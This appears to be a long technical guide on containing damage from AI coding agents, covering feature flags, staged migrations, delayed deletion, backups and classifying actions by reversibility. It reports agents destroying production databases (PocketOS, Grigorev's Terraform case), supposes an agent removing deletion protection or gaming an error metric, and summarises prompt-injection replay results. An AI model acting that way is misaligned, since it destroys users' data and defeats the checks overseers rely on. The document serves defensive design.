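Suppose the new delivery calculation charges some customers twice the correct amount, and staff turn off the flag after 20 minutes. New customers get the right price again, but the orders table still contains 600 wrong charges, and the payment provider has already collected the money. The flag only controls which code runs next, so staff must still correct the table or restore the affected rows from a copy, and refund the customers.

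They can find the 600 orders more easily if the program recorded which calculation it used for each one. FeatBit recommends that a release plan also cover requests in progress and queued work. For example, if the new code has already queued tomorrow's charges, the shop will still collect them even if someone turns the flag off first.

The old code must also be able to read what the new code saved. If the new calculation leaves the charge blank for free deliveries and the old code can't handle a blank, turning off the flag causes a second fault. Staff should test turning the flag off with data the new code wrote.

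### Changing a database in stages

Changes to a database's structure are harder to put behind a flag, because every customer shares the same tables. Programmers can avoid a sudden switch by keeping the old and new structures side by side for a while. Suppose the shop stores each customer's address as one piece of text in an `address` column, and an agent's change would split it into separate columns for street, town and postcode.

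| Step | What changes | How to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Add | A migration creates the new, empty columns. The program starts saving every new or edited address in both forms. | Stop saving to the new columns and delete them. |
| Copy | A separate program fills the new columns for existing customers, in small batches. | Empty the new columns and copy again. |
| Switch | A flag moves customers to code that reads the new columns, from 1 to 100 per cent. The program still saves both forms. | Turn off the flag. |
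| **Remove** | The program stops saving the old form, and a later migration deletes the `address` column. | **After the deletion, only a backup has the old text.** |

The program should start saving both forms before copying begins. Otherwise, a customer who moves house after their record is copied will have the new address in one column and the old one in the others. The copying program should also skip customers whose new columns already contain an address, or it may overwrite recent data.

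During the switch, the application reads some customers' addresses from the old column and others from the new ones, so both must be correct. A script can compare the two versions for every customer and report differences before staff turn the flag on for more customers. Turning the flag off is safe only while the application still saves both versions. Once it stops updating the old column, turning the flag off would give customers outdated addresses unless staff first refill that column from the new ones.

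Deleting the old address column is the step that nobody can reverse within the live database. Staff could join the street, town and postcode together again, but that would not restore text the copying program may have dropped because it fitted none of the new columns, such as a customer's note to "leave parcels at number 12". Staff can correct the copy while the old column still exists.

An agent can reasonably carry out the first three steps with ordinary checks, but the deletion, like any destructive migration, needs a later release and a person's approval. PostgreSQL table permissions can't enforce this difference, because a role must own the table to add or delete a column. The program that applies migrations therefore has to recognise the deletion, using labels such as Prisma 8's, and block it.

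### Agents that release their own changes

In April 2026 Cloudflare proposed letting agents control the release of code as well as write it. An agent would write new code behind a flag and deploy it with the flag off. It would then turn the flag on for itself or a small test group, measure the results in production, and widen the exposure if they looked good. If something broke, it would turn the flag off. People would set the boundaries but wouldn't need to follow each stage.

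Releasing an agent's change gradually behind a feature flag has advantages over letting the agent change production directly. Tests in production can reveal faults that staging misses, and an agent can monitor a release overnight. But the flag limits damage only if the whole change is behind it. An agent that also upgrades a shared library, or edits a line outside the flag's condition, changes the program for everyone as soon as it deploys. AWS describes a review agent that looks for such gaps and gives the example of a new tax calculation at checkout with no flag.

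A wrong flag setting can also spread fast. Cloudflare's flag service copies each change across its network within seconds, so an agent that sets a rollout to 100% instead of 1% releases the change to every customer almost immediately. The announcement mentions a full record of who changed each flag, which helps staff investigate afterwards, but it describes no limit on how far or how fast an agent can expand a rollout.

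A more detailed design that AWS published in 2026 does include some fixed limits. A team states a goal, such as increasing the share of visitors who add a product to their basket. An agent proposes a change, creates a flag, has the coding agent Kiro write the code, and merges it after an automated review. The agent then compares the old and new versions on 10 per cent of traffic. If the new version does better, LaunchDarkly's software sends it more traffic in steps, and turns off the flag if errors increase.

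The team can't choose the error rate as its goal, because AWS reserves it as an independent safety check. AWS also restricts the agent's merging and deployment tools to one code repository, one branch and one application, and sets these limits in the server that runs the tools, not in the agent's prompt. But AWS DevOps Agent both runs the whole process and reviews the change before the merge, so it may well misread the goal in the same way in both roles.

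AWS tried the design on a demonstration shop with simulated visitors. When AWS created a spike in errors, LaunchDarkly turned off the flag within seconds. The published error rates were 0.507 per cent for the new version and 0.498 per cent for the old one, from about 500 samples of each. If each sample is one visitor, that is two or three errors for each version, far too few to tell them apart. The demonstration is good evidence that the switch works, but it does little to show that the test behind it can detect a fault.

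There is little independent evidence on whether flags reduce the harm from agent-written code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) follows code from five coding agents after real projects accepted it, but its research questions concern quality, maintenance, vulnerabilities and review, not flags. DoorDash's figures measure how well agents remove flags. Most other numbers come from vendors' surveys. Harness' *AI is writing more code than ever* reports that only 29 per cent of organisations measure the effect of AI tools on their teams. In LaunchDarkly's 2026 survey, summarised in Plushcap's *AI generated code ships fast but runtime control hasn't kept up*, 94 per cent of engineering leaders said AI had sped up coding and 91 per cent said they were more cautious about deploying changes. Both companies sell flag software, and these answers don't show whether flags prevented any damage. The case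 for flags rests mainly on the reasoning that a faulty change does less harm when fewer users are exposed to it, and on experience with code written by people.

### Who may change the flag, the metrics and the stopping rule

An agent that decides when its own change reaches more users is partly judging its own work. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) considers agents that change their own prompts, tools or settings, and argues that whatever proposes a change shouldn't control the test for keeping it. Lonkar's framework fixes the measurements and thresholds before the test and requires new data for each revised version. Lonkar supports the framework with proofs and a simulation but hasn't tried it on a real agent. Still, the same separation makes sense for an agent that releases software.

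For the shop, it might look like this:

| Setting | What the agent may do | Who else controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own new flag, up to 1% | turn it on | any engineer can turn it off |
| Higher exposure | request it | a release program, after a fixed wait and passed checks |
| Turning its own flag off | do it at any time | the automatic stop and any engineer |
| Metrics and thresholds | read them | the team that owns the service, before the release |
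| Stopping rule | read it | the same team |
| Other flags, including kill switches | nothing | engineers on duty |

An agent can make a metric misleading without meaning to. Suppose its delivery calculation fails for some postcodes, raising the error rate, and the agent "fixes" this with code that catches every error and charges £0. The error rate falls to zero, the release continues, and the shop delivers those orders free. At least one measurement should therefore come from outside the code the agent can edit, such as the average delivery charge that the payment provider collects. The release should also stop if the measurements go missing. During Google's outage, some customers' monitoring failed along with the services being monitored.

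The stopping rule also has to limit repeated attempts. If a check catches a fault 80 per cent of the time, a faulty change has a 20 per cent chance of passing on each attempt. An agent that can submit the same change up to five times has about a 67 per cent chance of getting it through (1 − 0.8⁵). AWS's design lets the agent retry a failed review up to three times before it must ask for help. A stricter rule would require a person to review the change after the first automatic stop in production, because by then the fault has already reached customers.

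These limits work only if the agent's credential enforces them. A key that can edit every flag in the project lets the agent skip the stages and turn off a working feature or someone else's kill switch. In terms of W(K), the worst action is then a change to any flag at full exposure. The release program should hold that key and let the agent submit only the name of its own flag and a request to go up one stage or back to zero.

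## Delayed deletion, backups and restoring lost data

After an agent deletes a table from the live database, staff can restore it only from another copy. An ordinary replica won't help because it applies the same `DROP TABLE` almost instantly, as GitLab's *How we used delayed replication for disaster recovery with PostgreSQL* (2019) warns.

To restore lost data, staff need a copy that the deletion hasn't reached and that the agent's credentials can't delete. They may have one because the service waits before destroying data, a replica is deliberately kept behind the live database, or a backup survives elsewhere.

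### A waiting period before deletion

With delayed deletion, a service marks data as deleted immediately but destroys it only after a fixed period, during which somebody can cancel the deletion. The shop chain could do this by adding a `deleted_at` column to its orders table. The website would ignore any order with a date in that column, and a nightly program would remove orders marked more than 30 days ago. If an agent marked the wrong 500 orders, staff could clear the dates with one command. But the agent's role must not own the table or have permission to run `DELETE`, or the agent could delete the rows without the wait.

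Cloud hosts apply the same idea to whole disks. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes what happens when somebody deletes a volume from Railway's dashboard:

1. Railway checks that the person is an administrator and, if they have set up two-factor login, asks for a second proof of identity.
2. It records a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators.
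3. A background program waits. If somebody cancels, the program clears the deletion time and restores the volume.
4. If nobody cancels, it destroys the volume.

If the waiting program fails, Railway clears the deletion time and the data survives. But in the code Abdelwahab published, a request that lacked the delay setting or the user's name led to immediate deletion. Rejecting such a request would have been safer.

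Until late April 2026, Railway's 48-hour wait applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. The PocketOS agent used `volumeDelete`, a command in Railway's programming interface that destroyed a volume at once. Eleven days before that accident, antjanlaban (2026) described in *Postgress volume lost* using the same command to remove one of two conflicting volumes and picking the one that held production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent. Scripts and agents typically work through the programming interface, so the protection was missing where fast mistakes were most likely. Railway added the wait to the interface after the PocketOS accident, according to Abdelwahab.

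According to a reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, administrators can cancel the deletion through the emailed link. Abdelwahab writes that users can also undo it from the dashboard. Either way, somebody has to notice the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a volume on Friday evening, the deletion becomes final on Sunday evening.

Putting a Railway volume back into use doesn't cancel its scheduled deletion. In August 2026, egartei5 reported in *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume* that they had recreated a lost database service, attached the old volume and got the website running again. Railway was still due to destroy the volume on 12 August unless somebody cancelled the deletion.

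The wait can also mislead whoever requested the deletion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon complained that Railway kept reporting a volume as deleted while it stayed on the list. The user repeated the deletion several times before learning that the first request had worked and the volume was in its 48-hour wait. An agent that made the same mistake might look for a more forceful command, so the reply to the first request should mention the wait, as meirelon suggested.

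Delayed deletion covers only the operations its designers included. On Railway, it applies to deleting a volume but not to wiping one, according to a reply to muckenhammer-create (2026) in *Production Data Loss*. It also doesn't apply to commands run inside the database. In May 2026, docrocket-mad lost a business's booking, customer and financial records to one such command, as described in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The volume was intact, so there was no volume deletion to cancel, and nobody had turned on Railway's optional backups.

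### How PocketOS got its data back

PocketOS's founder, Crane, at first believed the company's data was gone. Railway's dashboard showed no backups because deleting the volume had also deleted their entries. According to Botcrawl, the company fell back on a three-month-old copy and began rebuilding customer records from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails, even for customers who haven't set up any backups. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, used them to restore the data in under an hour on Sunday evening, two days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's 27 April announcement of the recovery.

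The accounts differ on how much data was recovered. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data, while The Deep Dive reports that three months of data are still missing. Before the recovery, PocketOS used a copy that was three months old, so The Deep Dive may have described the situation at that time.

Railway has since delayed the deletion of backups too. But customers can't schedule or test Railway's disaster backups, or count on Railway to use them. If Railway keeps them for every customer, antjanlaban's volume may also have been recoverable, but the employee who replied didn't offer to try. When docrocket-mad asked for the same rescue as PocketOS, they were told that the safeguard didn't cover commands inside a database. A company estimating its worst loss should assume that it can't recover data from these backups.

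### A replica that runs an hour late

A delayed replica receives changes from the primary immediately but waits before making them visible. PostgreSQL does this by holding back the commit record, which marks a change as final. It compares the record's timestamp with the replica's clock, and queries on the replica return the old data until the chosen delay has passed.

With a delay of one hour, a deletion at 14:00 looks like this:

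| Time | Event | Orders table on the delayed replica |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | the agent deletes the table on the primary | as it stood at 13:00 |
| 14:20 | staff could notice and pause the replay | as it stood at 13:20 |
| 15:00 | without a pause, the replica replays the deletion | gone |
| 15:30 | staff notice only now | gone for 30 minutes |

With a one-hour delay, staff who notice an error after 20 minutes have 40 minutes left to pause the replay, but if they notice after 90 minutes they have to restore a backup. More generally, if the delay is d and staff notice after t, they have d − t left to pause the replay, and must then apply changes covering about the same length of time to bring the paused copy up to the moment before the error. A longer delay gives people more time to notice, but lengthens the repair if they notice quickly.

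AWS's *Using delayed read replicas for Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL disaster recovery* sets out the repair for databases on Amazon RDS, its managed database service:

1. Pause the replay and check that it has stopped, which may take a moment.
2. Find a position in the log before the deletion. If the primary doesn't record the commands it runs, use a time instead.
3. Set the delay to zero, enter that position as the recovery target, and restart the replica.
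4. Resume the replay. The replica catches up to the target and pauses.
5. Check that the missing data is there.
6. Promote the replica to primary and send the company's software to it.

Skipping straight to promotion is dangerous. AWS's *Configuring delayed replication with RDS for PostgreSQL* warns that promotion ignores the delay and applies all the waiting changes at once. Someone who promotes the replica at 14:20 without setting a target therefore gets a new primary that is also missing the orders table.

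AWS writes that a company can recover this way within minutes, but in its own demonstration the replica reached its target 70 minutes after a user deleted the database. The target was about four minutes before the deletion, so on a live system the company would also have lost those four minutes of work.

GitLab, which hosts software projects, was using a replica with an eight-hour delay in 2018 when a user deleted a label from one of its projects. The deletion also removed the label's links to issues and proposed code changes. Staff paused the replica, spent 50 minutes replaying the log to just before the deletion, exported the label and its links, and added them to the live database. The whole repair took 90 minutes. Fetching an ordinary backup of about 2 TB would have taken roughly five hours before any replay could begin.

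Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL has supported delayed replicas, with delays of up to 24 hours, since August 2025 (AWS, *Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL now supports delayed read replicas*, 2025). Amazon Aurora MySQL added delayed replication in September 2026 (AWS, *Amazon Aurora MySQL now supports multi-source replication and delayed replication*, 2026).

Delayed replicas need maintenance. The log of changes waiting to be applied takes up storage. After a restart, an RDS replica stops receiving changes until the delay has passed, so the log builds up on the primary and can fill its disk. A major upgrade of the primary removes delayed replicas, and somebody has to recreate them. The replica is also usually in the same cloud account as the primary, so a key that can delete one may well be able to delete both.

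### Restoring a database to a chosen moment

Point-in-time restore doesn't need a second server running all the time. The company regularly makes a base backup, which is a copy of all the database's files, and continually saves the write-ahead log somewhere else. To restore the database, staff load the last base backup made before the error and replay the log up to the moment they choose. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, the replay can stop at any point after the base backup and still produce a consistent database.

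How much data a restore loses depends on how much of the log survives. If an agent ran a bad command inside a working database, the log is complete, and staff can stop the restore just before that command. If the agent deleted the whole disk, any changes not yet saved elsewhere are lost. According to Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery*, the newest restorable point for MySQL is about one minute behind the live database.

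The recovery time is roughly

T = time to notice and decide + time to fetch the base backup + time to replay the log + time to check and switch over

At GitLab, fetching the base backup took five hours, and in the worst case staff would then have had to replay 24 hours of log. The delayed replica had needed 50 minutes to replay less than eight hours of changes, so replaying a full day at a similar rate of activity would have taken at least another two and a half hours. More frequent base backups shorten the replay but not the download.

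The log can also have gaps. If Railway's PostgreSQL service can't reach its backup storage for a long time, it discards saved log entries once 5 GiB has accumulated. This keeps the shop's website running but shortens the period staff can restore to. Railway's MySQL service keeps the log until it has uploaded it, so the live disk may fill up instead. Either choice is defensible, but an administrator needs an alert when uploads stop.

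Railway's point-in-time restore also has to be turned on before the accident, since it can't reach back past the first base backup.

### Keeping the work done since the error

A restored database or a promoted delayed replica contains none of the valid work done after the chosen moment. If the agent damages the shop's database at 14:00 and staff replace it at 16:00 with a copy from 13:59, they lose two hours of new orders. It is usually better to restore the old copy beside the live database and copy over only the missing data, as GitLab did with its label. Railway's point-in-time restore creates a new service and leaves the original running.

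For example, a command meant to change only the Leeds branch's opening time could change every branch's to 09:00. By the time staff notice, the manager in Hull may already have entered a new time.

| Branch | Before the error | After the error | Now | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 10:00 | 09:00 | 09:00 | 09:00, as the developer asked |
| York | 08:00 | 09:00 | 09:00 | 08:00 |
| Hull | 10:00 | 09:00 | 08:30 | 08:30, the manager's new time |

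Staff can load the old table as `restored_branches` and run:

`UPDATE branches b SET opens = r.opens FROM restored_branches r WHERE b.id = r.id AND b.opens = '09:00' AND b.id <> 14`

The command leaves Hull alone because its time is no longer 09:00, and it excludes Leeds, which is branch 14. But it would wrongly change the time for a branch whose manager had deliberately chosen 09:00 since the error. To spot such cases, staff need a record of who changed each row and when. Restoring deleted rows raises a similar problem, because some customers in the old copy may have since asked the shop to delete their accounts.

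Staff may also have to roll back the program's code. Replit's *Data recovery* warns that restoring either the database or the app's code doesn't restore the other. If a bad migration renamed a column and staff restore only the database, the current code will look for the new column name, which the restored database doesn't have.

### Backups that disappear with the database

Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online learning community DataTalks.Club, lost the database of its course platform and every backup he could see on 26 February 2026. He describes a series of mistakes with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, written under the name alexeyondata. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list.

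Grigorev wanted a coding agent, Claude Code, to set up a second website. The agent advised keeping it separate, but he added it to the course platform's Terraform project to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had left the state file, Terraform's record of the resources it manages, on his old computer, so Terraform began creating everything again. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive containing the old state file, and the agent unpacked it without his noticing, so Terraform's record now described the production system. When the agent suggested `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to finish the cleanup, Grigorev let it go ahead.

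The command deleted the database, the servers and the network. It also deleted the automatic snapshots, because the request to AWS was to remove everything. To get help quickly, Grigorev had to buy a support plan that added about 10 per cent to his bill. AWS's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows of students' answers.

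In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev doesn't blame the agent, since he saw the command and allowed it. He had counted on a nightly backup without knowing that deleting the database could delete the backup too. Like PocketOS, he recovered his data only because the provider had a copy that its customer couldn't see.

Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. AWS now blocks deletion of the database until somebody turns the protection off. This would probably have stopped the February accident, but he acknowledges that anyone with the right access can remove the protection from the command line. An agent might do so to get past the block. He also exports a copy of the database every night to files that Terraform doesn't manage. They are in the same AWS account, which he considers a reasonable trade-off for a one-person project, but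 he would use separate accounts for a larger team.

### Copies the agent can't delete

A business that couldn't survive losing its data should keep at least one backup in a second cloud account. No credential in the production account should be able to delete anything in the backup account. Either a program in the backup account can fetch the copies with a credential that can only read from production, or production can send them with a credential that can only add new files. Staff who administer both accounts should keep their keys for the backup account off any machine where an agent works.

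In the shop's example, a control-plane key that could delete the database and its backups raised the worst data loss to £900,000. If a nightly copy survives in a second account, the loss falls to at most a day's orders, or about £48,000 at £2,000 an hour. Also saving the database's log to that account every few minutes would reduce the loss much further.

Many backup systems use a more powerful credential than they need. Railway's point-in-time restore stores its log with a key that can read and write, with no read-only version available. Railway also passes this key to the restored database, so anyone who can see that database's settings can write to the original's archive. A developer who restores a copy for an agent to investigate may therefore give the agent write access to the original's backups.

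Write-once storage protects files even from someone with powerful credentials. Each file gets a retention date when it is saved, and the storage service refuses every request to change or delete the file before that date. In the strictest form, even the account's administrator can't bring the date forward. The company has to pay for the storage until then, and it can't delete a customer's details early if it saved more than it should have. If the backups are encrypted, the company must protect the decryption key just as carefully, because nobody can read the backups if an agent deletes the key.

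Administrators have long underestimated this risk. In a 2021 interview with USENIX, an association for computing professionals, the systems administrator Ski Kacoroski recalled that disaster plans made before a ransomware attack covered events such as power cuts and earthquakes. Kacoroski had never considered that something could destroy the backups so easily.

### Errors that outlast the backups

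A backup must also be older than the error. Different copies reach back for very different periods:

| Copy | How far back it reaches |
|---|---|
| Delayed replica on Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL | up to 24 hours |
| Deleted volume on Railway | 48 hours |
| Point-in-time restore on Replit | 7 or 28 days, depending on the plan |
| Point-in-time restore on Railway | about 4 weeks for PostgreSQL, 7 days for MySQL |
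| Scheduled backups on Railway | daily for 6 days, weekly for 1 month, monthly for 3 months |

Someone usually notices a missing table within minutes, but small errors can continue for weeks. Suppose an agent writes a nightly cleanup script that wrongly blanks the delivery notes of a few customers each time it runs, and staff discover this after 40 days. With 28 days of history, the oldest state they can restore is from day 12, so they need an older backup to recover the notes blanked on the first 12 nights.

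Railway's monthly backups would reach far enough back, but the last one before the script's first run could predate it by almost a month, so recent notes would be missing. Wiping the volume also deletes all of its backups, a weakness they share with Grigorev's snapshots. To guard against this, Railway recommends logical dumps (exported copies of the data). A company might save one every month in write-once storage and keep it for a year. Regular checks on the data, such as counting how many customers have delivery notes, could also reveal the fault well before the history runs out.

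### Backups nobody has restored

In October 2026 an AI agent reportedly deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show, a month before its premiere. The claim came from unnamed sources quoted by the newspaper *Aftonbladet*, who said the production company had given the agent access to the server that held the edited episodes (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown.

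TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an agent had acted independently and blamed human error. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, points out that this denial left open whether AI was involved in some other way. Five days later Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation had found no AI involvement. TV4 has an interest in protecting its reputation, but no named source has publicly supported the original claim, so the case is weak evidence about agents.

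Lindqvist said the backup hadn't worked. The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the season again, but the premiere moved from November to 2027. A working backup might have prevented months of delay, whoever deleted the episodes.

Restoring a backup is the only reliable way to find out whether it works. After his accident, Grigorev set up a program that does this at about three every morning. It builds a new database from the latest automatic backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and counts the rows in one table. It then stops the new database but keeps it for a day, so a recent copy is available if production fails.

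A row count shows that the database opens and one table can be read, but it could miss that the backup is a week old or lacks other tables. A better test would also look for an order from the previous day and compare the totals of the main tables with production. The company should also run this test on the copy in the second account, using only the keys and instructions that would survive the loss of the production account.

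## Which actions can be undone, and effects that reach other people

Suppose the shop chain's agent refunds the wrong 40 customers and emails each of them to tell them. Staff can restore the orders table from a backup, but that doesn't bring back the money or remove the emails from inboxes. A company therefore needs to know, before an agent acts, whether anyone could undo the action and what effects would remain.

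### Five classes of action

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi sort actions by what it takes to recover from a call that did exactly what the agent asked for. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Class | Recovery | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | nothing to recover | reading a file | act freely |
| R1, restorable | exact return to the earlier state | editing a private file after saving a copy | act, then tell the user |
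| R2, compensable | a further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee | ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | removing a colleague's access to a system | ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | none | sending a customer list to an outsider | never act without approval |

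An action is restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or the person it acts for already has permission to write that state back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Suppose an agent mistakenly sets the Leeds branch's opening time to 09:00. The database log contains the old time and the agent's role can write it back, but the correction doesn't undo the effect on a customer who has already read the wrong time on the website and waited outside the locked shop for an hour.

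The class can also depend on details that aren't in the tool's name. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web page, closed the browser tab and reopened it with the browser's restore command. Chromium and Firefox brought back unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari didn't. All three lost unsaved text in a richer editor. The classifier therefore has rules that depend on a call's inputs, and it puts any call it doesn't recognise in R4.

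The researchers classified 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol servers, putting 62.1 per cent in R0 and 21.5 per cent in R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 were irreversible and 31 restorable. These figures describe the tools available, not how often agents use them, so they don't conflict with Anthropic's estimate of 0.8 per cent of calls.

The protocol's own labels give less information, because they don't show whether a tool marked as destructive has a workable compensation. Of 481 tools with comparable labels, the labels would put 118 in a different class than the researchers' list does. For 61 of those 118, the difference would change whether the agent has to ask for approval.

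The list is a draft that the researchers prepared with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. He or she agreed with the list on only 75 and rated 67 as harder to undo. Of the 31 tools listed as restorable, Sufi left just one in that class. Some of the disagreement is over whether to count notifications that a change sends incidentally. The review suggests that the list understates how hard actions are to undo, but Sufi accepted most of the ratings in batches from an AI's proposals, so it's hard to say which set is more accurate. A company should check the tools it actually uses.

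### Undoing a change after a colleague has edited the file

Restoring even a good saved copy can cause damage if somebody has worked on the file since. Waghmare and Sufi made an edit on an agent's behalf, sometimes added a later edit by another person, and then tried three ways of undoing the first edit.

| Later edit | Restore the whole old file | Restore only if the file is unchanged | Merge the changes |
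|---|---|---|---|
| none | restores the file | restores the file | restores the file |
| another paragraph | erases the later edit | leaves the file alone | removes only the agent's edit |
| the same line | erases the later edit | leaves the file alone | leaves the file alone |

Each result was the same in all four versions of the test file. The merge gave the best results, but a person still had to decide what to keep when both edits touched the same line.

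The researchers found the same problem in SQLite, a small database that runs inside other programs. A tool created a table, another person added a row, and the undo command deleted the table along with that person's row. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the starting state would have passed despite the lost data.

In Git, the usual way to undo the latest commit (a saved set of changes) is to move the branch back by one commit. In one test, a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, so this removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's, though the colleague's file was still on the disk. The error didn't occur when the program first checked that the agent's commit was still the latest. In another test, the agent's commit completed a merge of two branches. Undoing it restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge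 was in progress.

An undo program should therefore confirm that the mistake is gone and that everyone else's later work is still there. In the SQLite tests, a conditional correction like the one for the branches' opening times restored the old value and preserved later changes to other rows. If somebody had since changed the same row, the correction did nothing. But in every test the later edit was complete before the undo began, so the results don't show what happens if two people write at the same time.

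### Asking for approval according to class

The same study tested whether the classes could help decide when an agent should ask a person. The researchers took 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two public collections of agent tests and worked out where two rules would have paused the agent. The simpler rule asked before every call that writes. The other, the researchers' own guard, asked before calls in R2 to R4. Once the agent had read any data, the guard also asked before calls that could send data to a destination not on an approved list.

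In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in the material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of them, and the researchers could link the success to a particular action in 29 of those. The guard would have paused all 29 actions, and the simple rule would have paused 18. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have made 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule.

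The guard caught the 11 additional actions only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since a web address can carry data out. When the researchers counted such visits as ordinary reading, the guard also caught only 18, so on these runs the five classes alone caught no more than a rule that requires confirmation before every write.

Both rules would also have interrupted people often. Of the 770 ordinary runs in which the agent succeeded, the guard would have let only 119 finish without a request. The replay set the budget for compensable actions at zero, and a company could reduce the interruptions by approving a larger one. Nobody has tried the guard in live use, and a replay can't show whether people would have read the requests or what the agent would have done after a refusal. The harmful actions in the replay also came from attackers, so the replay is weak evidence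 about mistakes an agent makes without an attacker.

### An order that fails halfway

Many jobs combine actions from several classes. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, were trying to stop long database jobs from holding up short ones. They proposed splitting a long job into a sequence of smaller transactions and letting other work run in between. The system guarantees that either every transaction finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that did. In the usual notation, each step Tᵢ has a compensation Cᵢ. If step j fails, the system runs

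Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Each completed step is already visible to everyone else, so other people may act on it before the job fails.

Suppose an agent handles a £60 order for a shop's last kettle. It charges the card, reserves the kettle, emails a confirmation and then tries to book a courier. No courier serves the address, so the order fails and the program works backwards through the completed steps.

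| Completed step | Compensation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Email the confirmation | send a correction | **neither reversed nor fully offset:** the customer may have read the first email and cancelled another order |
| Reserve the kettle | release it | **reversed**, unless another customer saw "out of stock" and left |
| Charge £60 | refund £60 | **offset:** the statement shows both payments, and the refund takes days |

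Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. *Revisable by Design* lists a sent email followed by a correction as an example of compensation, while *Can You Undo It?* puts any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4. The content seems to matter more than the channel. A correction may be enough for a wrong delivery date, but it does little for a customer whose medical details went to a stranger.

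Changing the order of the steps prevents most of the harm. The agent can reserve the kettle and book the courier first, then charge the card, and send the email last. If the courier is unavailable, the program only has to release the kettle. Similarly, the program can hold outgoing messages and payments in a queue until the whole job has passed its checks, as in Cordon, a system described by Wang and colleagues. Reordering can't help if a job needs two irreversible steps that can each fail. For example, if the agent buys non-refundable train and concert tickets from different sellers, the second purchase may fail after the first has gone through.

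A program also doesn't always have to undo the whole job. *Revisable by Design* presents a method for when users change their instructions while an agent is working. The method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, returns to the point just before it, and keeps the work done up to then. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, the method discarded 14.6 times fewer steps than starting again, with results of statistically indistinguishable quality. The paper also proves, from its definitions, that once the agent has taken the conflicting action, no planning method can avoid the work of compensating for it. Only different tools or a different order of work can avoid that.

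Compensation requires its own permissions. An agent that can refund the £60 may also be able to refund any other order, which adds a new way to lose money. A safer design gives the refund key to a separate program that accepts only refunds matching a charge from the same failed order.

### Three systems that apply undo to agents

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to groups of agents. Its example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with five bookings, each paired with a cancellation on the airline's, hotel's or railway's terms. A graph records which bookings depend on which. If a flight falls through, the system uses the graph to find the affected hotel and train bookings, cancels them, and replans that part of the trip. The system keeps confirmation numbers, prices and cancellation deadlines outside the model, because a model may forget them during a long task and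 then be unable to cancel the right booking.

The tests were planning problems, so they provide little evidence about whether real cancellations would succeed. In one, a family was preparing a Thanksgiving dinner when the father's flight was delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7, working alone, produced a new plan that left the oven unattended, halved the time allowed for the drive from the airport and served dinner late. SagaLLM gave the travel and cooking rules to separate checking agents that each had very little else to read. Chang and Geng report that plans followed the rules better this way. They ran the tests in March 2025 with models much weaker than today's, which may need less help to follow such rules.

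*STRATUS*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, applies undo to the repair of cloud services. Separate agents detect a fault, diagnose it and attempt a repair. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), STRATUS saves a checkpoint before each attempt and lists the actions taken. It then checks a measure of the fault's severity, and if the attempt hasn't met the required standard, an undo agent reverses the actions. The repair agent can then try something else without leftover changes from the first attempt.

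Chen and colleagues report in *STRATUS* that their system succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two sets of repair problems. This suggests undo can help agents finish their work as well as limit damage. Undo suits cloud repair because most actions change settings the company controls. But the undo agent can't help a customer whose payment failed while the wrong repair was in place.

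POLAR tries to predict, before a call runs, whether anyone could undo it. A person first writes down how each tool in a particular business can be reversed. For each proposed call, POLAR searches these rules for a sequence of steps that would undo it and gives each step a score:

- an exact reversal scores w, the author's confidence in the rule, which is at most 1
- a reversal that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds now, and 0 otherwise
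- a compensation scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss reflects costs such as a cancellation fee
- a step that uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0

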